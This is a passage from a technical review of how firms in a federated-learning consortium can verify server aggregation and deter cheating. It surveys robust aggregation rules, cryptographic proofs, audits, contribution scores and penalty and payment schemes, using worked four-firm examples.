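Lesaignoux and colleagues let the operator see every update. Two other designs hide the updates by dividing the work between servers.

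*PRoVeFL* can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on encrypted updates. Each server handles a different part of every update, and all the servers must cooperate to decrypt anything. For Krum, the servers see the differences between updates only after multiplication by a secret random number, which preserves their order. The servers check each other's results against commitments from the participants. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops.

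One honest server is enough for this check. If A and C each run a server, A can't falsify the differences without C noticing, even if B helps, because the check doesn't depend on a secret that B knows. B could still help A breach privacy. If B tells A that its value is 2 and A sees 74, A can work out that the random multiplier is 37 and use it to read other firms' differences. *PRoVeFL* prevents this by also adding a random offset to each value.

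The commitments have a more serious weakness. For each value $u$ in its update, a participant publishes $g^u$, where $g$ is public, without the random number that a Pedersen commitment includes, so anyone can find $u$ by guessing, as with plain hashes. If the firms round their values to 16 bits, a table of 65,536 entries is enough to read every update. The firms should not adopt the scheme without fixing this.

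The amount of traffic depends on the aggregation rule. With 100,000 parameters and two servers, Krum's traffic grew from 0.11 GB for 10 participants to 26 GB for 200, while FLTrust needed 0.5 GB for 200.

*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the participants calculate their own FLTrust weights. Each participant multiplies its update by its weight, encrypts the result and proves that the weight is correct. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates. The other server holds the decryption key and decrypts only the totals. The paper reports that this method is about 100 times faster than existing ones, mainly because the participants do the complicated calculations on unencrypted data.

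These proofs protect against dishonest participants but not against a dishonest server that holds the key. That server also supplies the reference data, so if A ran it and used its own data, C and D would have to prove that their own weights were zero.

It also creates the keys for the proofs. Fan and colleagues use Groth16, a proof system that needs a secret setup, so if A did this step alone, it could help B forge a proof for any weight. All four firms should do the setup together.

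| | Lesaignoux and colleagues | *PRoVeFL* | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checks cover | Scores, exclusions and the average | The servers' comparisons of updates | Each participant's own weight |
| Who checks | Anyone who can read the log | The other server | The server that adds up the updates |
| Who must not collude | The operator and a participant, unless there are input proofs | All the servers together | The two servers, or the key-holding server and any participant |
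| Source of the reference | The sum of the scaled updates | The servers, if the rule is FLTrust | The key-holding server |

### Weights based on data size

None of these proofs shows that a firm has as much data as it says. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a "weight attack" that exploits this. Attackers either have little data and claim a normal amount, or have a normal amount and claim much more. When A and B each reported 700 examples instead of 300, the average rose from 0.5 to 1.1.

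A robust rule can make the problem worse. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of hospital data, points out that if a robust rule weights participants by data size, its breaking point depends on the attackers' share of the data instead of their number. Suppose the four firms use a weighted median, the value at which half of the total weight is reached. With 300 examples each, the two camps are tied and the result is 0.5. If A and B each claim 301, they account for 602 of the 1,202 claimed examples, and the median jumps to +2. The same lie would have almost no effect under plain averaging.

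*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedDua, a method that estimates a participant's data size from its training. Suppose each training step uses 10 examples and changes the model by about 0.01. If one pass through the data changes it by 0.3, the participant took about 30 steps and has about 300 examples. Real steps don't all point in the same direction, so a small additional network on the participant's computer estimates a correction factor. The server compares this factor with values it has learned to expect. The server can replace a false data size with its own estimate and exclude a participant that keeps lying.

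In the tests, 10 of 100 participants trained in each round, and one participant claimed three times as much data as it had. The false claim reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points under four averaging methods. With FedDua, accuracy was nearly the same as with honest reports. FedDua improved results by an average of 3.17% over three datasets, and its extra network added less than 10% to the participants' computation.

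FedDua is less suitable for the four firms. B could copy its 300 examples until it had 700, and would then actually take 70 steps. The method also assumes that the server is honest, so A could claim that C's reported data size was false and replace it with a lower estimate. An independent audit of the firms' databases would find the copies without giving A this power. The firms could also agree on equal weights, which would make overstating data size pointless.

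**Weights based on fairness scores.** In *Fairis* (2026), Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues weight participants by how fairly their models treat different groups of people. Each participant reports a score $F_k$ between 0 and 1. This is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the model correctly recognises positive cases. The participant's weight is

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

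where $\eta$ is a number slightly above 1. The fairer the model, the larger its weight.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a colluding group's total weight falls whenever any member's score rises. The group therefore has the most weight when all its members score zero. Suppose $\eta$ is 1.25 and C and D both score 0.05. A and B can then have at most 2.5/4.9, or 51%, of the weight, compared with the 70% they got by overstating their data. If A and B score 0.45 each, their share falls to 40%.

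The proof assumes that the server is honest, that the firms report their scores truthfully, and that the colluding group is a minority. A and B are half of the firms, not a minority, although the formula works as long as at least one firm is outside the group. Trivedi and colleagues tested only one attacker among three participants. On Taiwanese credit data, the attacker's weight fell from an equal share of 0.333 to 0.198, or to 0.152 when it attacked more strongly, while its accuracy changed by less than four points. On US income data, an attacker sometimes got slightly more than an equal share because the honest participants' models were even less fair.

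Most importantly for the four firms, the scores measure bias between groups of people, not between companies. A and B could treat men and women equally and still push the parameter in the direction they prefer.

### Caps on updates

A small weight doesn't help if a participant can send an arbitrarily large update. Trivedi and colleagues therefore combine their weights with clipping, so that a participant can move the shared model by at most its weight times the cap. The same limit applies to the four firms. With equal weights and a cap of 3, exaggeration has the following effect:

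| Updates of A, B, C and D | Average |
|---|---|
| +2, +2, −1, −1 (honest) | 0.5 |
| +2, +3, −1, −1 (B exaggerates) | 0.75 |
| +3, +3, −1, −1 (A and B exaggerate) | 1.0 |

Without a cap, B alone could move the average to 1.1 by sending 4.4, or to any other value by sending a different number. With the cap and correct weights, A and B can push the average no higher than 1.0. If they overstate their data to get weights of 0.35 each and both send +3, the average is 1.8.

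Each firm can prove that its committed update is within the cap, so nobody has to trust A to apply the cap. The time required varies greatly between systems. For a model with 818,000 parameters, *PRoVeFL* reports 79 minutes for RoFL, an earlier system that checks the size of hidden updates, 18 seconds for ELSA, which uses two servers, and about one second for its own system.

A cap can also harm an honest firm. If D's honest update in one round is −5, the cap shortens it to −3 and the average rises from −0.5 to 0. In tests by Trivedi and colleagues, clipping shortened 9% to 31% of the honest updates, depending on the configuration. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes biases in existing clipping methods and proposes a rule that reduces them.

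The firms should choose the cap before the project starts, using trial runs on each firm's data. If A chose it from its own updates, it could set a cap of 2 that never affected those updates but shortened D's occasional large ones.

### A filter can be correct and unfair

In the example with two parameters, the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues correctly excluded D for sending (0, 1). D had made no mistake. Its customers were different, which was why the project needed its data. The proof would still be valid if the filter excluded D in every round, but the finished model might then work badly for D's customers.

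Many robust rules have this weakness. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the median, Krum and similar rules rely heavily on the assumption that honest participants have similar data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* criticises the usual tests, which divide standard datasets among 20 to 100 artificial participants, and instead examines which real hospitals lose accuracy.

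The formal guarantees don't help D either. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the classical condition requires the result to lie within the range of the honest updates, and that practical rules often don't meet even this condition. If all four firms are honest, the range for their single parameter runs from −1 to +2, so both the 1.1 from secretly changed weights and the 2.0 from A's reference data satisfy the condition.

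A threshold that adapts to the scores can exclude firms even when their updates are almost alike. Suppose firms A, B, C and D score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89, and the threshold is the mean, 0.92. The filter rejects C and D. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of this kind can discard up to half of the honest participants. They propose an additional test that rejects nobody unless the scores fall into two clearly separate groups. Here the gaps between neighbouring scores are equal, so the test would keep all four firms.

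Another of their options weights each accepted update by 1/(1 − score), so an update scoring 0.95 counts twice as much as one scoring 0.90. This reduces the influence of attackers that the filter missed, but also of honest firms with slightly unusual data.

The four firms can reduce these risks without giving up filtering:

- **Trial runs.** Before the project starts, the firms run the filter on updates that an auditor has confirmed to be honest. If it rejects D much more often than the others, they should change it.
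- **A limit on exclusions.** If the filter rejects the same firm in more than, say, 5 of 100 rounds, the firms stop and investigate.
- **Review by an auditor.** The auditor repeats D's training, as it would for a suspicious update from B. If the result matches D's commitment, the auditor only has to check that the data are genuine.
- **Caps instead of exclusion.** A cap reduces the influence of an unusual update but doesn't remove it. With four known firms, a cap and an audit may be enough without a filter.

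## Testing the trained model for favouritism

Even if the filter follows the agreed rule in every round, the model can work badly for D's customers. The firms can find this out only by testing the model. The tests need no cryptography, and C and D can run them without A's permission.

### Measuring the model on private data

Each firm sets aside test cases before training starts and keeps them secret. When the finished model arrives, the firms compare fingerprints of their copies, because a mismatch alone would require an explanation from A. If the copies match, each firm measures the model's accuracy on its own cases.

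Suppose each firm has 2,000 test cases, and the model gets 90% of A's right and 87% of C's. Both figures would change a little with a different sample of cases. The standard error measures this variation. For the difference between the two figures, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.010$$

or about one percentage point. The gap is three times as large, and chance alone would produce such a gap only about three times in 1,000 tests. The model really does work better on A's cases than on C's.

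This gap doesn't show that A cheated. Extra weight for A and B would produce it, but C's customers may also be harder to predict, or C's records may contain more errors. A could also falsely report 87% to hide its lead, so an independent auditor should run the test at both firms.

### Comparing gains over local training

Each firm can also train a model on its own data alone and measure how much better the shared model is. This accounts for how difficult its cases are. The table shows accuracy in percent for two ways the same gap could have arisen.

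| | A alone | A shared | A's gain | C alone | C shared | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's cases are harder | 88 | 90 | +2 | 80 | 87 | +7 |
| C gains little | 83 | 90 | +7 | 86 | 87 | +1 |

In the first history, C profits more from the project than A does. In the second, C gains little over training alone, as did the victims of SelfishAttack, so C has reason to be suspicious. But large contributors can also gain little from honest averaging, as in MELLODDY.

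Small gains are also hard to measure. C should test both models on the same 2,000 cases and count the cases where only one is right. If the shared model corrects 70 of the local model's errors and makes 50 new ones, the gain is 20 cases, or one percentage point. The standard error is about √(70 + 50) ≈ 11 cases, so C can't be sure it gained anything.

### Replaying the logged rounds

An auditor can attribute the gap to the server only by replaying the rounds with the agreed weights. For each round, the auditor checks the stored messages against the logged fingerprints, confirms that no update on the closed list is missing, applies the agreed rule and compares the result with the model that A announced. In the four-firm example, the replay gives 3.5, so A departed from the rule if it announced 4.1.

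If the server departed from the aggregation rule in the last round, the replay also produces the honest model, which C can test. If the honest model scores 89% and the released one 87%, the departure lowered C's score by two percentage points. If the departure happened in round 300 of 500, the replay proves it but can't produce the honest final model, because the firms computed all their later updates from the wrong starting point. They would have to train again from round 300 to get that model.

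The auditor needs the signed rule, the closed lists and the message log described earlier, and each firm's receipt for its copy of every model. If the updates are masked and the rule is a plain average, every firm can hold the log and replay it. If the rule includes a filter, which compares individual updates, an auditor may need to see them unmasked, but the other firms should not. Wu and colleagues show that a server can recover a participant's update by repeating the aggregation without it, so the auditor should report only whether the results match.

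*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) describes a log of this kind built on a blockchain. Participants store their updates elsewhere and publish only fingerprints. The operator sorts the updates before averaging them, because computers round after each addition and a different order can change the last digits. An auditor can then repeat the calculation and compare fingerprints. In a test with 200 participants and 12 rounds, the system needed 5,026 blockchain transactions, and the model was exactly as accurate as without it. By the same formula, four firms would need about 5,000 transactions for 500 rounds, although a log that they keep themselves would be enough.

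Balla and Lalis describe the result as accountability, not as proof of correct aggregation. The operator still decides which updates to count as retrieved. If A falsely reported that D's file was unavailable, the round would continue without D, and D would lose its deposit. The auditor would see D's fingerprint in the log but couldn't tell whether the file had been available. The signed receipts described earlier would help D in this case.

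Outsiders can sometimes rerun a filter without seeing the updates. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes publishing disguised updates for a filter that rejects any update pointing away from the server's reference. Suppose the update is (2, −1) and the reference is (1, 1). The server multiplies the update by (3, −3) and the reference by (5, −5), which gives (6, 3) and (5, −5). Multiplying these value by value and adding the products gives 15, which is 15 times the true result of 1. The sign is still positive, so outsiders can tell that the update passes the filter.

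The scheme is meant to convince customers who use the finished model, and it assumes that the server is honest towards the participants. But here A would generate all the disguises itself. The disguise is also weak because it multiplies every value of an update by the same number, varying only the sign, so anyone who reads the record can see which parameters a firm's data changed most.

### Replaying a participant's training

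If every round matches, the server applied the rule, but B may have sent a false update. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by repeating parts of the participants' training. Each participant commits to its training data and updates before a random draw decides which steps to audit. A committee then repeats those steps through secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate together on data that none of them can read.

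This calculation gives slightly different results from a graphics card, so Su and colleagues first measure the differences in honest training steps and use them to set limits. When they audited every step, the method rejected all the false updates from four kinds of attack and no honest ones. Auditing 1% of the steps was about 99 times faster than auditing all of them.

B could still pass this audit after duplicating its data to get more weight, because the audit checks the training but not the data. The audit also requires an honest majority on the committee, so the four firms would have to recruit outsiders.

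The results of these replays determine what the firms should investigate next.

| Finding | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A round doesn't match | Error or fraud at the server | Recalculate or retrain from that round |
| All rounds match, but D is missing from several | Outages or deliberate omission | Compare receipts and connection records |
| All rounds match, but B's updates are unusual | Unusual data or a shaped update | Repeat B's training and audit its data |
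| All rounds match and nothing is unusual | Different data, or a rule that suits some firms better | Change the rule for the next project |

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Contribution scores measure how much each firm improved the model, not whether the model favours one of them. Suppose firms A, B and C train a model together. A and B hold the same kind of data, and C's data are different. The firms measure how many points of accuracy each possible group of them would add to the starting model.

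| Group | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 6 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C, or B and C | 12 |
| All three | 12 |

Leave-one-out, described earlier, gives C a score of 12 − 6 = 6. A and B each score 12 − 12 = 0 because either can replace the other, although together their data are worth 6 points.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a firm adds over all the orders in which the firms could join. For $N$ firms and a gain $v(S)$ for each group $S$, firm $i$ gets

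$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

Three firms can join in six orders. A adds 6 points in the three orders where it joins before B, and nothing in the other three, so its average value is 3. B's value is also 3, and C's is 6 because C always adds 6. The values add up to the full gain of 12.

The exact calculation covers every possible group of firms, including the empty one, so there are 16 groups for four firms and more than a million for 20. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) considers the calculation intractable for more than 20 firms. To avoid training a model for each group, many methods combine the updates the firms already sent in a round.

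An operator can bias the scores through its choice of test data. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026), for example, measures quality on a dataset held by the server. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the need to agree on a test set and the computing time as the two main limits of Shapley scores. *ZK-Value* (2026) offers zero-knowledge proofs that let any third party check such a valuation. These proofs would stop A from announcing false scores, but not from proposing test data that favour it. Instead, the firms could each supply the same number of test cases and leave them with an auditor.

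Keeping the test data secret matters because an attacker that knows it can target the score. Pejo and colleagues assume such an attacker, which also sees the other participants' updates. One example they give is a participant that, like A, hosts the server while others can verify only the scoring. In a test on income data with five similar participants, repeating the attack that raises the attacker's own score increased that score by 236% on average under a fast approximation of the Shapley value. The attack also improved the model, so monitoring the model's quality wouldn't reveal it. The attack that lowers a rival's score needed only 1% to 3% of the test data, but over many rounds it visibly damaged the model.

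Small differences between scores mean little even when everyone is honest. Pejo and colleagues gave five participants image labels that ranged from fully correct to fully random. The same approximation gave each participant about a fifth of the total, and a participant with 75% random labels scored highest.

### Scores when the updates are masked

With secure aggregation, the server can't calculate the quality of each group because it sees only the total. Each firm can still test four models: the starting model, the starting model plus its own update, the finished model, and the finished model minus its own update. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) builds two scores from these.

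**Fair-Private** averages what a firm adds to the starting model and what it adds to the full group, then scales the scores to add up to the full gain. A adds 6 to the starting model and 0 to the full group, so its score is 3. But each firm reports its own figure, so a firm can get a larger share by exaggerating.

**Everybody-Else** uses the other firms' reports instead. Each firm measures what the rest contributed in two ways. It compares the finished model to one that has only its own update, and it compares the finished model without its own update to the starting model. For B, these comparisons give 12 − 6 = 6 and 12 − 0 = 12. A's score comes from the reports of B and C, after the same scaling.

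| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Fair-Private | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Everybody-Else | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Everybody-Else, A reports zero | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Everybody-Else, A and B report zero | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can lower the others' scores by under-reporting. The example shows that the scaling then raises that participant's own score, although its report never enters that score directly. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also assume that participants don't collude, but if A and B do, they can take everything from C. The paper suggests replacing the average of the reports with their median, but with four firms, A and B would supply two of the three reports that determine C's score.

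In honest tests, both scores did much better than leave-one-out. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared each method's ranking of nine participants with the ranking from the exact Shapley value, using four image datasets, three of them medical. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement was 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out, 0.83 to 0.98 for Fair-Private and 0.84 to 0.97 for Everybody-Else. The new scores were also better at giving last place to a participant that had falsified its labels.

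The server collects the reports and calculates the final scores, so A could alter them. The firms can prevent this by committing to their reports, then showing them to each other and calculating the scores themselves, since the formula is simple. C still couldn't check A's report, which depends on A's hidden update, but an auditor with access to that update could. The method also gives every participant the test data, which would help the attackers that Pejo and colleagues describe.

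*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) uses **group tests**. It puts participants into overlapping groups, and the server learns only each group's total. Suppose the groups are {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If the first and third produce bad models and the second a good one, participant 1 is the likely cause.

The test had 15 participants, of which one to seven were attackers. The table shows F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of attackers found with the share of accusations that were correct.

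| Data | Best variant, tests in every round | Same variant, best single round |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Skin images, uneven data | 0.80 to 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.76 |

Repeating the tests helped on all three, but uneven data, which consortia usually have, led to more errors. Testing in many rounds can also weaken privacy, because a participant's models become nearly identical late in training, so testing different groups reveals more about that participant.

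A's server designs the groups and runs the tests, so A could use them to accuse D. The method also doesn't suit four firms, because A can work out individual updates from the group totals. If a group has three firms, A can subtract its total from the full total to get the missing firm's update. If a group consists of A and one other firm, A can subtract its own update to get the other firm's.

### What to monitor during training

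Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, propose a monitoring plan for projects in which participants may improve their measured results without improving the model. The server combines public benchmarks, secret tests, and tests on pairs or groups of participants that look for related anomalies. It also monitors three warning signs:

- participation is falling
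- participation fluctuates strongly
- a growing number of participants have related incidents

If all three occur together, the server switches to stricter rules.

Secret tests can reduce both participation and real benefit. In a simulation where some participants cheated, Kim and colleagues reduced the weight of public tests from 100% to 20%. The gap between measured and real benefit shrank from 0.06 to 0.01, but participation fell from 67% to 60% and the real benefit fell slightly.

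When the number of audits is limited, one recommended method is to choose the participant whose audit would reduce cheating most, then the participant whose audit would add the largest further reduction, and so on. If each extra audit helps less than the one before, this method achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

In this plan, the server supervises the participants. An operator that allocates the audits is unlikely to audit itself, so C and D need the right to audit A, as well as tests that A can't see. The warning signs are also a poor fit, because participation doesn't change if A applies false weights while all four firms take part in every round. C would learn more by testing each new model on its own secret cases before starting to train.

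Participants have had more success against servers that manipulate the model to extract data. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that such attacks either leave obvious traces or depend on unrealistic conditions, such as a single training step per round. In their check, a participant trains the new model for five steps on 128 examples, which takes less than a second. The participant records the average, spread and largest value in the most vulnerable layers, then calculates how many standard deviations each new figure lies from the earlier ones. The largest deviation stayed below 4,000 for an unmanipulated image model but reached almost 100 billion under one attack.

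This result doesn't carry over to a small bias. To extract data, a server has to distort the model until updates reveal individual examples, but honest training on slightly different data could have produced a parameter of 4.1 instead of 3.5, so the bias would not stand out. A can also spread the bias over many rounds. Wang and Li also observe that participants' own training partly overwrites the server's changes, which applies to both cases. C's training would pull the parameter back down, so A would have to repeat the bias or save it for the last round.

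### False alarms and missed cases

Any alarm based on accuracy can go off when the operator is honest, or stay silent when there is a real gap. Suppose C compares its accuracy with A's, and the standard error is one point, as in the first example.

| C raises the alarm if | No real gap | Real gap of 1 point | Real gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test shows a gap above 2 points | 2% | 16% | 84% |
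| One test shows a gap above 3 points | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| Any of 25 tests shows a gap above 2 points | 44% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| The average of 25 tests is above 0.6 points | 0.1% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

A stricter limit prevents false alarms but misses more real gaps. Repeating the test and reacting to any single bad result catches almost every real gap, but it produces a false alarm almost half the time when the operator is honest. Averaging the 25 results avoids both problems, because random errors mostly cancel out and a steady gap remains. C should therefore set the number of tests and the limit in advance.

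Averaging the 25 tests reduces sampling error only if each test uses new cases. At 2,000 cases per test, each firm would need 50,000. This may be the only accuracy test that can detect a slow, small bias, but legitimate differences between the firms' data also persist from test to test. More tests therefore make C more certain that a gap exists, but not that A caused it.

Replaying the server's sum avoids both weaknesses if the firms calculate in whole numbers. An honest server's result always matches the replay, and a single mismatch shows that the server departed from the rule. The replay also takes little enough computation to repeat every round.

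Repeating a participant's training takes a lot of computation, so the firms would probably audit only a sample of rounds. If they audit each round with 1% probability, the chance of auditing at least one round in which B cheated is 99% if B cheats in all 500 rounds, 63% if it cheats in 100, and 1% if it cheats only in the last. The sample should therefore always include the last round.

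## Making biased aggregation unprofitable

An audit deters firm A only if A would lose more from being discovered than it expects to gain from biasing the average. A biased average can benefit A both by improving its own model and by making its rivals' models worse.

### Firms that gain from each other's errors

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, put both motives into one formula. In the simplest version, $N$ firms estimate an unknown number $\mu$, each from its own data. They send their estimates to a server, which returns the average. Firm $i$ then receives the reward

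$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \|\theta^j - \mu\|^2 - \lambda_i \|\theta^i - \mu\|^2$$

where $\theta^j$ is firm $j$'s final estimate. The first term is the average error of the firm's rivals, and the second is its own error. The number $\lambda_i$ is large if the firm cares more about its own accuracy than about harming the others.

A firm can add random noise to the estimate it sends and then subtract the noise's effect from the average it gets back, so only its rivals are left with a less accurate average. With four firms, noise of size $\alpha$ adds $\alpha^2/16$ to the error of every rival that trusts the average. More noise is always better for the sender, so Dorner and colleagues find no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise. In an equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Without a change to the rules, the firms would gain nothing from working together.

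The remedy is a payment. Each firm pays a rate $q$ times the squared distance between its update $m_i$ and the average $\bar{m}$, and the other firms share this money equally. Its net payment is

$$q\,\|m_i - \bar{m}\|^2 - \frac{q}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\|m_j - \bar{m}\|^2$$

With four firms, noise now costs its sender $8q\alpha^2/16$ on average and still earns it $\alpha^2/16$, so honesty is the best reply to honest rivals if $q$ is above 1/8. With $N$ firms, the threshold is $1/((N-1)^2-1)$. The payments always sum to zero, and honest firms expect to pay nothing on balance. If the others are honest, a firm also prefers joining to working alone if $\lambda_i$ exceeds $N/(N-1)^2$, which is 4/9 for four firms.

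Dorner and colleagues tested the payments on handwritten characters and on the sentiment of tweets, with three randomly chosen participants in each of 10,650 rounds. When the payment rate was high enough, participants did best by adding almost no noise. On the character task, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 on average over ten runs, while strong noise raised the model's error measure by 0.042. The tweet task needed a higher rate because noise did more damage there.

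If the firms can't use money, the server can send a noisier model to any firm whose update is far from the average. Dorner and colleagues corrected the theorem behind this version after an attempt to formalise it with a language model exposed a gap. A firm that ignores the server's model loses nothing by receiving a noisy one, so it can send unlimited noise. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm relies on the shared result at least a little.

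### Motives that come from different data

Firms can have a reason to cheat even if they don't compete. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four participants and one parameter. A parameter value of 0 best fits participant 1's data, and a value of 2 best fits participant 3's. Honest training ends at 1.25. If participant 1 triples its updates, training ends at about 0.94, which lowers participant 1's error from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises participant 3's from 3.69 to 5.39.

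The payments under their rule also sum to zero across all participants. They prove that if the others are honest, a participant does best by being nearly honest, and loses almost nothing by being fully honest. In tests on characters, tweets and text prediction, the rule removed the incentive to inflate updates. It also worked with median-based aggregation and with federated averaging, which the proof doesn't cover.

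*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) addresses firms that contribute less because their data would help a competitor. The firms decide how much artificial training data to generate, and those that contribute less compensate those that contribute more. The payment from one firm to another is the gap between their estimated errors, multiplied by how strongly they compete and by an agreed rate. If A's estimated error is 0.20 and C's is 0.30, with a competition factor of 0.5 and a rate of €10 million, C pays A €0.5 million. In the paper's simulations, stronger competition reduced both the amount of data generated and the total benefit, and a higher rate increased both.

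The rate has a ceiling, because a firm would leave the federation if it had to pay a competitor more than it gains from that competitor's contribution. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to Google closing its news service in Spain after a 2014 law required payments to publishers.

The estimated errors come from a formula that depends on how much data each firm has, so in the four-firm example, A and B could overstate how much data they have, gain extra weight and collect money from C and D.

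### When the operator also handles the payments

Nguyen and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that calculates, collects and distributes the payments. If A runs the server, the scheme can reward the fraud. The table shows the four firms' payments under the formula of Dorner and colleagues, in multiples of $q$. A minus sign means the firm receives money.

| Case | Average | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
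|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B sends 4.4 | 1.1 | −5.76 | 7.68 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Honest updates, but A announces 1.1 | 1.1 | −2.40 | −2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| A, B and C send +2, D honestly sends −1 | 1.25 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 4.50 |

If B inflates its update, it pays 7.68, but three quarters of this goes to its partner A, so together they pay only 1.92. The proof covers only one cheating firm at a time, so it doesn't apply to such a pair.

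If A falsifies the average instead, C and D appear to be the outliers and have to pay A and B. The firms can prevent this by having an auditor calculate the payments from the logged updates. Even then, A would pay no penalty for announcing a false average, because the payments depend only on the updates, and A's update was honest.

In the last case, D pays because its customers differ from the other firms' customers. The proof that honest firms pay nothing on average treats the differences between firms as random, but D's would be the same in every round, so the consortium would be charging D for the data that make D useful to the others.

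These payment rules can therefore discipline participants, but the operator needs a separate penalty that depends on proof of what it did.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose that A gains $g$ by cheating and that an audit takes place with probability $p$. If the audit exposes the fraud, A loses the gain and pays a fine $F$. It expects to gain $(1-p)g$ and to pay $pF$, so cheating doesn't pay if

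$$F > \frac{(1-p)\,g}{p}$$

For a gain of €2 million, the fine has to be above these amounts:

| Chance of an audit | Fine |
|---|---|
| 1% | €198 million |
| 10% | €18 million |
| 50% | €2 million |
| 90% | €0.22 million |

If A can keep its gain after discovery, the fine has to exceed $g/p$, which is €20 million when $p$ is 10%. It is safer to assume that A keeps the gain, since a court can't easily take away a market lead.

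Repeated cheating is easier to deter. If A cheats in all 30 rounds of a project and the firms audit each round independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that they audit at least one is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. A fine of roughly €90,000 would then be enough to deter A from cheating for the same €2 million gain. But A could choose to cheat in just one round. If each of the 30 rounds is worth about €67,000 to A, the fine has to be above €600,000 to deter this. If the last round alone is worth €2 million, the fine has to be €18 million again, which is another reason to audit that round every time.

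The formula relies on several assumptions:

- **Every audit finds the fraud.** If audits find it only half the time, a 10% chance of an audit is worth 5%, and the fine rises to €38 million.
- **The firms can collect the fine.** If A has deposited €5 million and the firms can't get more, the chance of an audit has to be above $g/(g+F)$ = 2/7, or 29%.
- **Nobody bribes the auditor.** With a fine of €18 million, discovery costs A €20 million including the lost gain, so A would pay the auditor almost that much to stay silent. A larger fine makes a larger bribe worthwhile. A second auditor, whom the firms choose at random after the project, makes bribery riskier.
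- **The gain includes the partner's share.** If B also gains €2 million and can compensate A, the fine has to be twice as large.

Raising the chance of an audit is usually better than raising the fine. The firms can replay the server's sum in every round, which brings $p$ close to 100% for false arithmetic. They need large fines mainly for frauds that take a lot of work to check, such as overstated data.

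A large fine also needs reliable evidence, such as a replay in whole-number arithmetic. A single accuracy test with a two-point limit is not reliable enough, because it gives a false alarm 2% of the time. With a fine of €18 million, each test would cost an honest operator €360,000 on average, which would deter companies from running the server.

### Deposits and tickets in AuditFL

A fine is easier to collect if the money is already locked up. AuditFL, the blockchain-based log from Balla and Lalis, also puts the money for each round under the control of a smart contract, a program that the blockchain runs. A round works like this:

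1. The operator publishes the starting model's identifier and fixed rules for deadlines, deposits, aggregation and scoring. It pays money into a reward pool.
2. A participant reserves a ticket for the round and locks a deposit.
3. It trains, puts its update in shared storage and publishes the update's identifier, a hash, under its ticket.
4. After the deadline, the operator fetches the updates, discards any with the wrong format, scores the rest and averages them.
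5. The operator submits the new model's identifier with lists of the included tickets, the refunds and the scores. The contract rejects the submission if it refers to an old round or to a ticket without a published update.
6. The contract credits the refunds and rewards, which the participants then withdraw.

A participant loses its deposit if it reserves a ticket and publishes nothing, or if the operator can't retrieve its update or finds it in the wrong format. Otherwise it gets the deposit back, even if its update earns no reward. The contract divides the round's pool $R$ according to the scores $s_j$:

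$$\text{pay}_j = R\,\frac{s_j^{\gamma}}{\sum_u s_u^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ lies between 1 and 2, and a higher value gives more of the money to the participants with the highest scores. Balla and Lalis suggest scoring an update by how much it improves the model on the operator's validation data, multiplied by a capped figure for the participant's data size.

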